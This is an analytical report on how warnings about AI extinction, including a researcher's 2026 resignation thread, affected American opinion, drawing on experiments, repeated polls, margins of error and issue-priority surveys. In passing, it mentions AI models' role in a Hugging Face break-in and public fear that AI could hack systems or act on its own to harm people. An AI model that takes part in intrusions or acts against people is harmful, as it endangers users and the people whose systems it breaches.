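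Support for a six-month pause followed a different pattern from support for an agency. The fearful article raised support for a pause the most, and people who felt hopeful after reading were less inclined to support one. This makes sense, since a reader who has just heard that researchers are making good progress on safety has less reason to want a pause. Campaigners for an agency and campaigners for a pause might therefore do best with different articles. But Roniger wrote all three articles herself, admits that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and says that her study alone cannot support solid recommendations.

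An experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025 also found a gap between views of AI and views of regulation. In May 2024 the researchers surveyed 3,165 Americans from a panel matched to the census on age, gender, education, region and race. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI. The control group read nothing more, while the others read a mock news article of roughly 400 words on either AI's benefits or its risks. The two articles covered the same subjects. In education, for example, the benefit was personalised teaching and the risk was that pupils would never learn to write.

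The article on risks worsened people's expectations of how AI will affect work, health care, safety, education and quality of life by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale. It raised the importance they gave to federal regulation by only 0.21 points, and their agreement that scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI applications by 0.31. The article on benefits improved expectations by 0.40 points and had no detectable effect on views of regulation.

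Opinions about regulation therefore moved much less than opinions about AI. If most people favoured regulation from the start, the gloomy article could not have raised support much, but the cheerful one could have lowered it a lot and did not. Perhaps many people think a useful technology needs rules as much as a dangerous one does. Neither article was mainly about extinction, so the figures may not apply to warnings like Coxon's.

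The April 2023 surveys seem to contradict this, but they did not always test a warning on its own. In the Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium*, the share who said AI laboratories should pause for at least six months rose from 24% to 39% after respondents read one article or watched one video. Support for a government moratorium, if the laboratories did not pause quickly, rose from 22% to 35%. Several of the items argued openly for a pause, and support was highest, at 54%, among those who had watched either the computer scientist Stuart Russell on why experiments "must be paused" or the psychologist Gary Marcus on why AI "needs a six-month pause". These viewers heard about a danger and a remedy together, so their answers cannot show what effect hearing about the danger alone would have had.

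The same surveys suggest that wanting a pause and trusting the government to impose one are separate opinions. Before respondents saw anything, only 70% of those who wanted the laboratories to pause also wanted the government to enforce it; afterwards, 80% did. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) likewise treats trust in government and perceived risk as separate possible predictors of support for slowing AI down or banning some advanced systems.

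People can also support rules on AI without fearing catastrophe, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show researchers which passages please or annoy them. Engagious ran these tests in July and August 2026 with groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants supported six measures, including government testing of AI systems and a compulsory off switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

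The groups had different doubts about government. Conservatives distrusted bureaucracy and disliked "more regulation" in general, but grudgingly accepted specific measures. Some liberals liked the measures but doubted that anyone would enforce them properly, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Some conservative men feared that American rules would not bind China, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. More evidence of danger would not answer any of these objections, because they are about the remedy.

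### Who gives the warning, and how concrete it is

None of these experiments compared a departing researcher with other messengers. The nearest evidence comes from the dial tests. In the July script, Engagious used the fears of Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the three men with an account of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. The firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and concludes that people needed a real case before they found the larger danger plausible.

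The result is suggestive, but Engagious did not run a controlled comparison and gives no figures for the size of the effect. The August script also included an acknowledgement that the risk sounded like science fiction, and it replaced a weak argument about AI making people stupid with one about AI being dehumanising. The sessions were at least two weeks apart. Any of these differences, or a different mix of participants, could account for some of the improvement. To separate the effect of the messenger from that of the event, the firm would have needed to assign the two scripts at random on the same day.

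Other research does support the idea that concrete stories work better. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment in which every story about harm from AI increased concern, but stories about an identifiable victim increased it significantly more than statistical ones. Participants rated these stories as more vivid, and in a mediation analysis vividness accounted for the difference. This method is hard to apply to extinction, because everyone would be a victim and it hasn't happened yet. Coxon's thread named no victim, but reporters could show his face and describe the shares he had given up, so the concrete part of the story was Coxon rather than the danger.

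In the April 2023 surveys, more than 80% of participants shown an item from The Economist, CNBC, CNN or Time expressed some trust in the outlet, compared with 55% to 62% for Fox News. About half of those who saw an item from The Economist, CNBC or CNN, or Yudkowsky's essay in Time, became more aware of AI as a possible cause of extinction, compared with about 30% for Fox. Yet the Fox video raised the average estimate of the likelihood of extinction by about 8 points, as much as The Economist's item did. The Existential Risk Observatory suspects that a few viewers who trusted Fox raised their estimates a great deal. The differences between outlets could equally be due to the items themselves, since no two outlets carried the same text.

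### What carries over to ordinary life

The studies differ in how well they can separate a warning's effect from other influences, and in whether participants also heard opposing views.

| Study | Participants | A group without the warning? | Opposing arguments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 Americans and Britons | Yes | No, though a separate group read about benefits |
| Roniger | 1,200 Americans | Yes | Only in the wording of the question on a pause |
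| Science Communication experiment | 3,165 Americans | Yes | No, though a separate group read about benefits |
| Existential Risk Observatory, first surveys | 500 Americans and Dutch people | No | No systematic test |
| Existential Risk Observatory, April 2023 | 350 Americans | No | No systematic test |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 people at a lecture | No | Yes, from the interviewer |
| Engagious | Conservative and liberal focus groups | No | Yes, in a script by the same firm |

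Even the best of these designs makes sure that people see the warning. In the Science Communication experiment, the survey ended for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article page. At home, those people would have scrolled past the article, and the warning would probably not have affected them. Because the rule applied only to the groups given an article, those groups may also have ended up with more patient people than the control group, which would make the comparison less clean than random assignment suggests.

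A short warning is closer to what most people see online, and it may have very little effect. In a 2021 American experiment, some participants read a single sentence saying that AI brings many dangers, will disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity". Among them, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who didn't read it. Many of the views that X counted for Coxon's thread probably lasted no longer than it takes to read that sentence.

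On the other hand, an experiment usually gives participants one warning, once. In September 2026 a person might have heard about Coxon on television, seen his colleagues agree with him online and discussed it at work, all within a few days. Repetition and conversation could make the effect larger than it is in experiments. None of these studies measured repetition or conversation, so it isn't known whether their estimates are too high or too low, or by how much.

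The participants were also volunteers. Hoes and Gilardi and the Existential Risk Observatory both recruited through Prolific, whose members are more liberal and more educated than the country as a whole. A reader of the April 2023 results pointed out that 74% of the participants had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. In the dial tests, liberals were more willing than conservatives to believe the heads of AI companies, so a sample with too many liberals could make a warning from them look more persuasive than it is. Hoes and Gilardi balanced their samples for ideology and gender, which partly corrects for this.

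The Harvard audience had chosen to attend a talk on a book whose title predicts that everyone dies, and its average estimate of the risk was 50.5% before Soares spoke. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers answering a similar question gave an average of 16.2% and a median of 5%, although their question, unlike the audience's, did not tell them to assume that development would go largely unimpeded. Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority was already 93% before the talk, so it had little room to rise, and it reached 96% afterwards. A less convinced audience might move more because it has more room to, or less because it is harder to persuade. Forty people answered the first poll but not the second, and if some of them left because they disliked the argument, the results from the 89 who remained make the talk look more persuasive than it was.

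People may also give the answer they think the researchers want. After a video about extinction, the purpose of asking about extinction again is fairly obvious. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that their audience may have felt some social pressure, which anonymous polling reduces but does not remove. Soares co-wrote the paper and was also the speaker whose persuasiveness they were measuring.

Researchers who ask people directly whether they have changed their minds run a greater risk of getting a polite yes from people who haven't. *Effective AI Outreach* describes a pilot in which people spent an average of three minutes on material about AI's catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. These figures are far larger than any in the controlled experiments, where researchers compare people's ratings without asking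 them whether their views have changed.

A control group only partly solves this problem, because people who read the warning can guess its purpose and the control group cannot. Behaviour is harder to fake than a rating. In one of their earlier experiments, Hoes and Gilardi asked participants to sign a petition for responsible AI development, and also asked whether they supported it, but their published article concentrates on the ratings of AI's capabilities, likelihood and impact. The Existential Risk Observatory asked people how likely they were to vote in an imaginary referendum on a pause. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average rose by 0.1 to 1.5 points, depending on the item. However, saying that one would vote takes no effort, and AI did not have to compete with other issues on the ballot.

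Most of the experiments measured opinion before participants could hear a reply to the warning. In politics, someone who reads that AI might kill everyone may hear the same day that the claim is advertising, that China will not stop, or that AI will cure cancer. Kestin put objections to Soares at Harvard, and estimates still rose, but Soares was there to answer each one. Engagious tested an optimistic script, and participants doubted many of its promises about health, food and growth. But the firm was looking for a persuasive case for safety rules, and the AI industry can pay for a better script than the one its critics wrote.

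All of these studies measured opinion in the same sitting as the warning or at the end of the same event. None reports contacting the participants again, so the studies don't show how long the effects lasted. The Existential Risk Observatory notes that about half of such effects tended to persist in previous research, but it did not investigate how long the effects it measured lasted.

Researchers on other subjects have followed up with their participants. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* describes an experiment on immigration in which participants watched a three-minute video or talked to a chatbot, then rated their agreement with a policy immediately and again five weeks later. Kestin and Soares could not easily have followed up, because they collected no names or addresses. A study on Prolific could do so with little more than a second invitation to the same people.

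## Whether opinion stays changed: polls from 2023 to 2026

Without follow-up experiments, the evidence on whether opinion stays changed has to come from national polls. Pollsters tend to write new questions for each survey, and a change of wording can easily shift a result by ten or twenty points, so the most useful polls are the few that repeated a question in the same words.

### Questions asked again in the same words

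The best evidence on the 2026 warnings is a pair of Reuters/Ipsos polls. The later one ran for six days and ended on 5 October 2026, four weeks after Coxon's resignation. In it, 62% of registered voters said AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind. Reuters reports that roughly the same share said so in August 2025, before the *Statement on Superintelligence*, the Hugging Face break-in, *Pacing the Frontier* and Coxon's resignation.

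The later poll included 3,526 registered voters. If the earlier one had about as many, sampling error could hide a real change of two or three points in either direction, but probably not a larger one.

The share who agreed did not rise between the August 2025 poll and the 2026 poll. Government Technology reported 58% for 2025, but that figure covers all adults. The 62% for 2026 covers only registered voters, who were evidently a little more likely to agree in 2025 as well.

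Voters did change their minds on another question in the same two polls. The share who said the US government should not use AI to choose the target of a military strike rose from 49% to 57%, so the polls could detect a shift of eight points. Warnings of extinction mostly don't address this subject, and American military involvement in Iran may have influenced voters more than the warnings did.

A Reuters/Ipsos poll gives a rough idea of opinion before the extinction statement of May 2023. On 17 May, two weeks before the statement, Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported that 61% believed AI could threaten civilisation. The pause letter and Hinton's departure from Google had already been in the news. The wording differed from the later polls, so the figures do not prove that belief stayed the same for three years, but they do make a large rise unlikely.

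The clearest lasting change came in 2023, in a poll series that asks a much broader question. Pew Research Center (2026) asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, and was still 50% in June 2025.

The three big warnings of spring 2023 all came between the first two of those readings. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only two weeks before the December poll, so nearly all of the chatbot's first eight months also fell between them. Millions of people were trying the technology for the first time, and many more were reading about it. A parent who worried that his daughter would use a chatbot to write her essays would also have counted as more concerned, even if he had never heard of Hinton.

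Other series moved in different directions after 2023. In an annual survey with Bentley University, Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Fox News polls showed worry about AI rising over roughly the same period that Gallup's figure fell. In December 2025, 63% of the 1,001 registered voters Fox News polled were extremely or very worried about AI, seven points more than two years earlier. Among voters under 30, the rise was 13 points.

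These results can all be right. A bookkeeper who finds AI useful at work may stop thinking it does more harm than good and also grow more worried about what the next version will do. But the results do not fit the idea that the 2023 warnings started a steady rise in every kind of concern.

By the summer of 2026, opinion of AI had clearly worsened. AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026), from a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, reports that 52% of Americans thought AI would do more to hurt society than help it, up from 44% in 2025. The share who expected more help than hurt fell from 22% to 14%. The 2026 sample had about a thousand people, so changes of this size are probably real.

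Coxon's resignation cannot have caused the rises in the AP-NORC and Gallup polls, because both came before it. AP-NORC (2026) interviewed its 1,036 respondents between 29 July and 10 August, a month before he resigned. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reported Gallup's rise in July. The AP-NORC interviews began the day after *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, so that letter could have contributed a little, along with everything else people had heard since 2025.

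### A rise of three points

Reuters/Ipsos asked the same question shortly before and shortly after Coxon's thread. In August 2026, 36% of Americans said AI was having a negative impact on society. In the poll of 17 to 20 September, 39% did, the highest share since the pollster began asking in March, according to The Straits Times. The three-point rise may well be chance rather than an effect of Coxon and his colleagues' warnings.

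Each poll covers only a sample, and another sample taken on the same day would have given a slightly different answer. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, which is the square root of p(1 − p)/n for a share p in a sample of n people. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If the August poll had about as many, and both are rounded to 1,280, the standard error is about 1.34 points for the 36% and 1.36 points for the 39%.

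Both results have sampling error, so the difference between them has a larger error than either one. Its standard error is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, or 1.91 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the 95% margin, about 3.7 points. Pollsters also weight their samples to match the population, which widens the margin to nearly 4 points.

The three-point rise is smaller than that. Opinion could have risen by almost seven points or fallen by nearly one. If opinion had not changed, two polls of this size would still differ by three points or more about one time in seven.

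The size of the August sample is unclear because Reuters/Ipsos ran more than one poll around then. Ipsos (2026) interviewed 4,505 adults from 29 July to 3 August. Ipsos' *President Trump Approval Rating* (2026) describes another poll, from 21 to 24 August, in the monthly series on politics. That series normally has a much smaller sample, and Ipsos (2026) gives 1,262 people for June. If the 36% came from the larger poll, the margin of error on the difference shrinks to just over 3 points, which is still larger than the rise. The published figures are also rounded, so the real gap between the samples could be anywhere between two and four points.

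Opinion may still have changed. A true rise of three points would mean about eight million more adults with a negative view, which would matter in politics. Each poll would need about 2,200 people to bring the margin of error on the change between polls down to three points. Several more months at 39% or above would also be convincing evidence of a rise, because chance alone would be unlikely to keep the figure that high for so long.

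### How far wording can move a result

In an October 2026 poll reported in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 57% of Americans said AI was bad for society. That was 18 points higher than in the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, but the results are not directly comparable because the polls asked different questions. Almost everyone in the October poll chose either "good" or "bad", while half the respondents in the September poll were unsure or gave no answer.

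In 2026, five pollsters asked Americans about AI's overall effect, and between 36% and 57% gave a negative answer. These polls include ones from Pew Research Center (*Americans predict AI’s impact on society, them will be more negative*, 2026) and the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026).

| When in 2026 | Source | What people judged | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Pew Research Center | AI's impact on society over the next 20 years | 40% |
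| June and July | Annenberg Public Policy Center | AI's impact on the United States over the next 10 years | 39% |
| July and August | AP-NORC | Whether AI will do more to help or to hurt society | 52% |
| August | The Straits Times, on Reuters/Ipsos | The impact AI is having on society | 36% |
| October | ABC News | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 57% |

Some of the spread may reflect real change over the year. But the AP-NORC and Reuters/Ipsos results from the summer are 16 points apart, and opinion is very unlikely to have shifted that far within a few weeks.

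Poll results on optimism are just as easy to misread. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 32% of 1,122 adult citizens expected AI's effects on society to be positive. Only 11% of respondents in the September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll called its impact positive. YouGov asked about future effects and Reuters/Ipsos about current ones, so a person who hopes for new medicines but has not seen any could answer "positive" in the first poll and not in the second.

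The same problem affects questions about extinction. Politico commissioned the London firm Public First to poll 2,064 American adults from 13 to 15 September 2026, days after Coxon's thread. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% said AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of it and 26% a moderate risk, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk. A month later, ABC's pollsters found that 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI.

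The figures from 2023 vary even more. In Axios' *Exclusive poll* that July, about three in four voters said AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Yet *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023), from the think tank Rethink Priorities, estimated that only 9% of Americans thought extinction caused by AI was at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty. Those estimates came from a survey of 2,444 adults, adjusted to match the population.

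The 9% from 2023 and the 63% from 2026 come from different questions, so they don't show that fear grew sevenfold. The earlier respondents judged the chance of extinction by a deadline, while the later ones rated a risk with no date. Most Americans agree that AI *could* destroy humanity, and have for as long as pollsters have asked the question that way. Far fewer say that it probably will, or that it will happen soon.

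In a second survey, Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 adults how likely AI was to cause extinction this century. The most common answer was around 1%, the median was 15% and the mean was 26%. A minority with very high estimates pulled up the mean, so a campaigner and a sceptic could give quite different impressions by quoting accurate figures from the same survey.

### Why 72% in 2023 and 48% in 2026 do not make a decline

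The apparent collapse in policy support comes from an invalid comparison. In July 2023, 72% of voters wanted to slow down AI development, and in September 2026, after three more years of warnings, 48% of adults wanted to pause it. The four best-documented readings on slowing or pausing AI show why these two figures can't be compared.

| Dates | Source | People asked | Choice offered | For | Against |
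|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 21 July 2023 | Axios | 1,001 voters | Slow AI development down or speed it up | 72% | 8% |
| Published September 2023 | Rethink Priorities | 2,444 adults | A temporary pause on some types of AI development | 51% | 25% |
| 13 to 15 September 2026 | The Blaze, on Politico | 2,064 adults | Pause AI development or let it continue | 48% | 31% |
| 17 to 20 September 2026 | The Straits Times, on Reuters/Ipsos | 1,277 adults | Whether a slowdown would be a good or a bad thing | 55% | 13% |

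Slowing down is a milder request than pausing, and the alternatives also differed. A voter who wanted somewhat more careful progress had to choose between slower and faster in 2023, but could choose continued development in 2026.

Two polls that offer different choices can give different results and both be accurate, without anyone having changed their mind. In a hypothetical group of 100 voters, 48 want AI companies to pause, 24 want them to slow down without stopping, 8 want them to speed up, and 20 have no opinion. If a poll offers "slow down" or "speed up", 72 choose "slow down" and 8 choose "speed up". If it offers "pause" or "continue", 48 choose "pause" and 32 choose "continue", because the 24 who want slower progress join the 8 who want faster progress. The real results in 2026 were 48% for a pause, 31% for continuing and 22% who did not know.

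The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution, commissioned the 2023 poll from YouGov. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports that 73% of the sample were white and 7% Hispanic, which it considered a little less representative than the sample's political balance. Neither the sponsorship nor the sample makes the 72% wrong, but a sponsor chooses the question, and "slow down or speed up" suited this one well.

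A fairer comparison for the 48% is the 51% who favoured a temporary pause in Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll. The match is still imperfect, because 20% of the earlier respondents were neutral and the pause covered only some types of AI. The two figures show no sign of a large change in either direction.

The polls of September 2026 agree fairly well if we allow for differences in wording. CBS News surveyed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September for *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Respondents preferred to slow AI down, and very few wanted to stop it completely. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. Many people evidently hold both opinions, which may be why a slowdown is more popular than a pause.

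Polls about the speed of AI development suggest the same thing. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports an AP-NORC poll from October 2026 in which 64% called AI's development too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence* had already reported 66% for "too fast" by June, before the summer's break-in and warnings. Different firms ran the polls, so the two-point gap isn't meaningful, but a large rise over the summer would probably have shown up.

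Even a ban can look popular when the alternative is very unattractive. In January 2025 the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute asked 1,228 people to choose between a ban on developing more powerful AI and no regulation at all. According to Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*, 48% preferred the ban and 18% preferred no regulation. That matches the 48% in the Politico poll, though a ban is a much harsher policy. When a middle option was available, 73% favoured safety requirements and approval by a government board before release.

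### Support that was already high

In most polls since 2023, about two-thirds or more of respondents have supported regulating AI. That leaves few people for a warning to win over, a limit survey researchers call a ceiling. Rethink Priorities found that 70% of Americans favoured regulation in 2023. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, which uses another national survey from that year, also found broad support, although people who trusted AI companies were less supportive of restrictions.

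Support was just as high shortly before the warnings of 2026. In August 2025, 68% of the 4,446 adults in Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) wanted the government to regulate AI to ensure public safety. In December 2025, eight in ten voters in the Fox News poll preferred careful development to rapid progress aimed at staying ahead of countries like China. Fox News (2026) polled 1,002 registered voters from 15 to 18 May 2026, almost four months before Coxon resigned. Of these, 40% called federal attention to AI regulation extremely urgent and 37% called it very urgent.

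Even if nobody had read his thread, a poll taken after it would therefore have found a large majority for regulation. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 80% of Democratic voters and 61% of Republican voters supported stricter regulation. These figures show that most voters agreed with the researchers, but not that the researchers had persuaded them.

The ceiling also hides changes in strength of feeling. Someone who mildly favoured regulation in May and was frightened enough to demand it in September would give the same answer both times. Pollsters could detect this change by repeating a question with graded answers, like the Fox scale of urgency. The people who have not yet agreed may also be unusually hard to persuade, because they distrust all regulation or pay no attention to the news.

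But the ceiling can't explain every flat result. In the August 2025 poll, 58% of adults said AI could risk the future of humankind, 20% disagreed, and 22% took neither side. This last group could still have become more worried, and warnings from scientists are supposed to help precisely those who haven't made up their minds. The similar result 14 months later suggests that few of them were persuaded, or that about as many other people became less worried.

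Support before the first warnings is harder to estimate because most of these polls began after March 2023. The pause letter had already made headlines by the time pollsters first asked many Americans about slowing AI down.

### What else happened in the same months

In the summer of 2026, Americans had many reasons to dislike AI that were unrelated to extinction, including hacking, data centres and fear for jobs.

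Hacking is the hardest influence to separate from the researchers' warnings, because the Hugging Face break-in seemed to confirm them. OpenAI disclosed its models' role in the break-in only eight days before AP-NORC started interviewing. In the October ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems, more than twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction. Some respondents who became more negative over the summer may have been worried about hackers getting into their bank accounts rather than about extinction.

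Negative views of data centres grew even faster. In Pew Research Center's *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (2026), the share who called them mostly bad for the environment rose from 39% in January to 54% in August, and the share who called them mostly bad for nearby quality of life rose from 30% to 49%. The August survey included 10,548 people, so these increases are far larger than chance would explain. They were similar among Republicans and Democrats.

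Yet people can turn against data centres without changing their view of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply, Annenberg survey finds* (2026) reports that opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July. Over the same months, the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country stayed at 39%, and the share who said the government had done too little to regulate it stayed at 68%. Frequent users of AI were more hopeful about it in other respects, but they opposed data centres as much as everyone else. These results weaken the case that data centres caused the general souring on AI, though the Annenberg interviews ended on 19 July, before most of the summer's news.

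Fear of job losses was widespread well before September. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in March that seven in ten Americans thought AI would reduce the number of jobs. It also reported that views of AI's effect on daily life and education were getting worse. In mid-May, 65% of the 2,064 adults polled by CBS News (2026) expected fewer jobs. The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI* (2026) reports that in June, 53% feared AI could put someone in their household out of work.

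In the September CBS poll, people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways, while age and party made little difference. That could mean that worry about work affects people's other opinions of AI, or that pessimistic people give negative answers to every question. Either way, someone who tells a pollster that AI is bad for society may be thinking of job losses.

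The calls from the companies' own leaders also make it hard to isolate the thread's effect on opinion. Amodei published his essay on pacing AI on 12 September, and the Politico interviews started the next day. Respondents who wanted a pause may have been agreeing with a chief executive they saw on television that morning. But Amodei was partly responding to Coxon, so if the thread prompted the essay and the essay persuaded voters, the thread had an indirect effect. Nobody knows how soon Amodei would have published the essay without the thread.

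Interview dates rule out Coxon as the cause of the AP-NORC and Gallup rises. They could show more if a pollster happened to be interviewing people when a warning broke. People interviewed on 7 September should have resembled those interviewed on 9 September in most ways, but only the second group could have heard of Coxon. A large difference between their answers would be fairly good evidence that his thread affected opinion, at least for a day or two.

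### Two older alarms

Pollsters surveyed Americans before and after two earlier frightening messages. One was *The Day After*, a television drama that ABC broadcast on 20 November 1983, in which nuclear missiles destroy Kansas City and survivors in a nearby town die slowly of radiation sickness. About 100 million people watched it.

Many commentators expected the film to turn the public against Ronald Reagan's nuclear policy. The political scientist William Adams and his students at George Washington University polled Americans just before and just after the broadcast, and found hardly any change in their views on nuclear weapons or the likelihood of war. This may be partly because almost everyone already thought that a nuclear war would be horrible. The film could also lead some viewers to want fewer missiles and others to want more, to deter a Soviet attack. In the argument over China,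 people who fear AI face a similar choice between slowing down and racing ahead.

The 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut, had a much larger effect. On 14 December a gunman killed 20 children and six staff. Gallup had long asked Americans whether the laws on selling firearms should be made stricter, made less strict or kept as they were. In October 2011, 43% wanted stricter laws. In a poll that ended eight days after the shooting, 58% did. By October 2013 the figure had fallen to 49%, and a year later it was 47%.

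About three-fifths of the rise had disappeared within ten months, and almost three-quarters within two years. The remaining four points were small enough to be due to chance. Support rose again after later shootings, reaching 67% in March 2018, a month after a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida. A poll taken in the week after a shooting therefore poorly predicted what people would think a year later.

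Newtown was a massacre with named victims, while Coxon described something that had not happened. An AI disaster that killed people might move opinion as sharply as Newtown did, but his thread apparently did not. Twelve days after it appeared, the share of Americans who called AI's impact negative was three points higher than in August, whereas support for stricter gun laws had risen 15 points after Newtown. If Coxon did move opinion on AI's impact, the change was probably small from the beginning.

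## Why most people agree but few make it a priority

In late September 2026, Quinnipiac University found that 91% of Americans considered guardrails on AI important. About two weeks later, AP-NORC found that 35% of people counted AI among the most important issues in their vote. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports both results. Far more people support guardrails than give AI priority, but the size of the gap is unclear. Pollsters in 2026 put the share who give AI priority anywhere from 1% to 44%, mostly because they measured priority in different ways.

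### Three ways to ask what matters

The hardest test for any issue is an open-ended question about the most important problem. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* (2026) asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and sorts the answers into categories. AI counts only if people think of it unprompted and consider it worse than any other problem that comes to mind. The nearest category, "Advancement of computers/technology", never rose above 1% in seven readings.

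In *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026) report a Pew Research Center survey that asked registered voters which one issue they most wanted to hear their local candidates for Congress talk about. Of these voters, 29% named an economic issue, 9% government ethics and 5% health care. The report lists the answers that reached at least 4%, and AI is not among them. But the interviews ended on 12 July, before the public knew about the Hugging Face break-in and two months before Coxon resigned.

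An open-ended poll question can also miss some concern about AI. A truck driver who expects self-driving trucks to take his job may answer "unemployment", and the pollster will not count his answer under technology.

The second method is to have people pick one issue from a list. The list reminds them of issues they might have forgotten, but they can't pick an issue that isn't on it. Navigator Research, a progressive polling group, asked 1,500 likely voters in competitive districts which issue Congress should make its top priority (*Congressional Battleground Issues Survey*, 2026). In May 2026, 1% chose AI. Navigator had run the survey four times since February 2025 without offering AI as an answer, so those earlier rounds can't show whether AI had become a higher or lower priority for voters.

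The Economist/YouGov poll also tracks which issue people consider most important. According to YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026), inflation has ranked first for four years and reached a new high in early October. When people can choose only one issue, a larger share for inflation means a smaller share for other issues, so AI's share could fall without anyone becoming less worried about it.

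The third method is an issue rating, in which people rate the importance of each issue separately. This produces much higher numbers. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), published on 8 October, 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote. It came 11th of 16 issues, just behind gun policy and just ahead of the size of the federal government. The economy came first with 84%. The 16 percentages add up to 823, so the average voter called about eight issues very important. A voter who prefers one candidate on some of those issues and another candidate on the rest can't vote according to all eight.

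Gallup ran an issue rating too, from 1 to 19 October. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reports that the economy, health care and the Iran war ranked highest. UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections* adds that climate change came last of 11 topics, with 29% calling it extremely important. For data-centre construction, the share was 30%. This is the closest Gallup's reported results come to a figure for AI, but voters may care about data centres because of noise, without thinking about extinction.

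| Survey | How people answered | Was AI an option? | Result for AI | Another issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniller and colleagues, July 2026 | Named one issue in their own words | Yes, if they thought of it | Below 4% | Health care, 5% |
| Navigator Research, May 2026 | Picked one issue from a list | Yes, for the first time | 1% | Conflict with Iran, 2% |
| Pew Research Center, October 2026 | Rated 16 issues | Yes | 44% "very important" | Health care, 68% |
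| AP-NORC, October 2026 | Said which issues were among the most important | Yes | 35% | Health care, 69% |
| Gallup, October 2026 | Rated 11 issues | Data-centre construction was | 30% "extremely important" | Health care, 50% |

Poll results for health care range from 5% to 69% depending on the method, so the low numbers for AI don't by themselves mean that people dismiss it. Even the number of answers allowed makes a large difference. In an AP-NORC poll that let people name up to five issues in their own words, about four in ten named health care, according to WTOP News' *These are Americans’ biggest priorities for the government in 2026* (2025).

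Gallup's polls before the 2022 midterms show the same gap for two other issues. In October 2022, 42% of voters rated abortion extremely important to their vote, and 40% said the same of crime. A month earlier, when Gallup asked Americans to name the single most important problem, 4% named abortion and 4% named crime, according to The Courier Express' *Economic issues are voters’ top priority, polling finds*.

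A single survey can also show both broad agreement about AI and the low priority people give it. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October 2026, 62% of registered voters said AI could risk the future of humankind, and Reuters reports that 84% saw it as a threat to American workers. The Straits Times' *Bipartisan majority of Americans blame Trump policies for rising costs* evidently describes the same survey, since the dates and number of respondents match, and reports that majorities of both Republicans and Democrats named the cost of living as their top concern.

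One poll seems to contradict the rest. NDTV's *US Midterms* reports that a September survey by Emerson put AI regulation among the most important factors in people's votes, along with the Iran war, jobs, tariffs, gas prices and immigration. Coxon's resignation that month may explain some of this. The ranking also depends on what else was on the list, and a high place means less if the list was short.

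A pick-one question is closer to an actual vote, because a voter has one vote for each office and has to put some issues ahead of others. Ratings are better at finding issues that could become decisive if the candidates disagreed about them or if something dramatic happened. Neither method separates concern about extinction from other concerns about AI. The 44% in Pew's poll includes people who care about AI because of jobs, electricity bills or their children's homework, so the share who would vote on the risk of extinction must be smaller, probably much smaller.

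### How a small group can outweigh a large one

When few people make an issue a priority, the side with more supporters can still influence fewer votes. In a hypothetical electorate of 1,000 people, 700 support a rule requiring AI companies to test their systems before release, 200 oppose it, and 100 have no opinion. If only 1% of the supporters but 5% of the opponents would choose a candidate because of the rule, it would decide the votes of 7 supporters and 10 opponents.

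The supporters therefore bring 7 votes (0.7% of the electorate) and the opponents bring 10 (1.0%). A candidate who backs the rule loses three more votes than she gains, even though supporters outnumber opponents by more than three to one.

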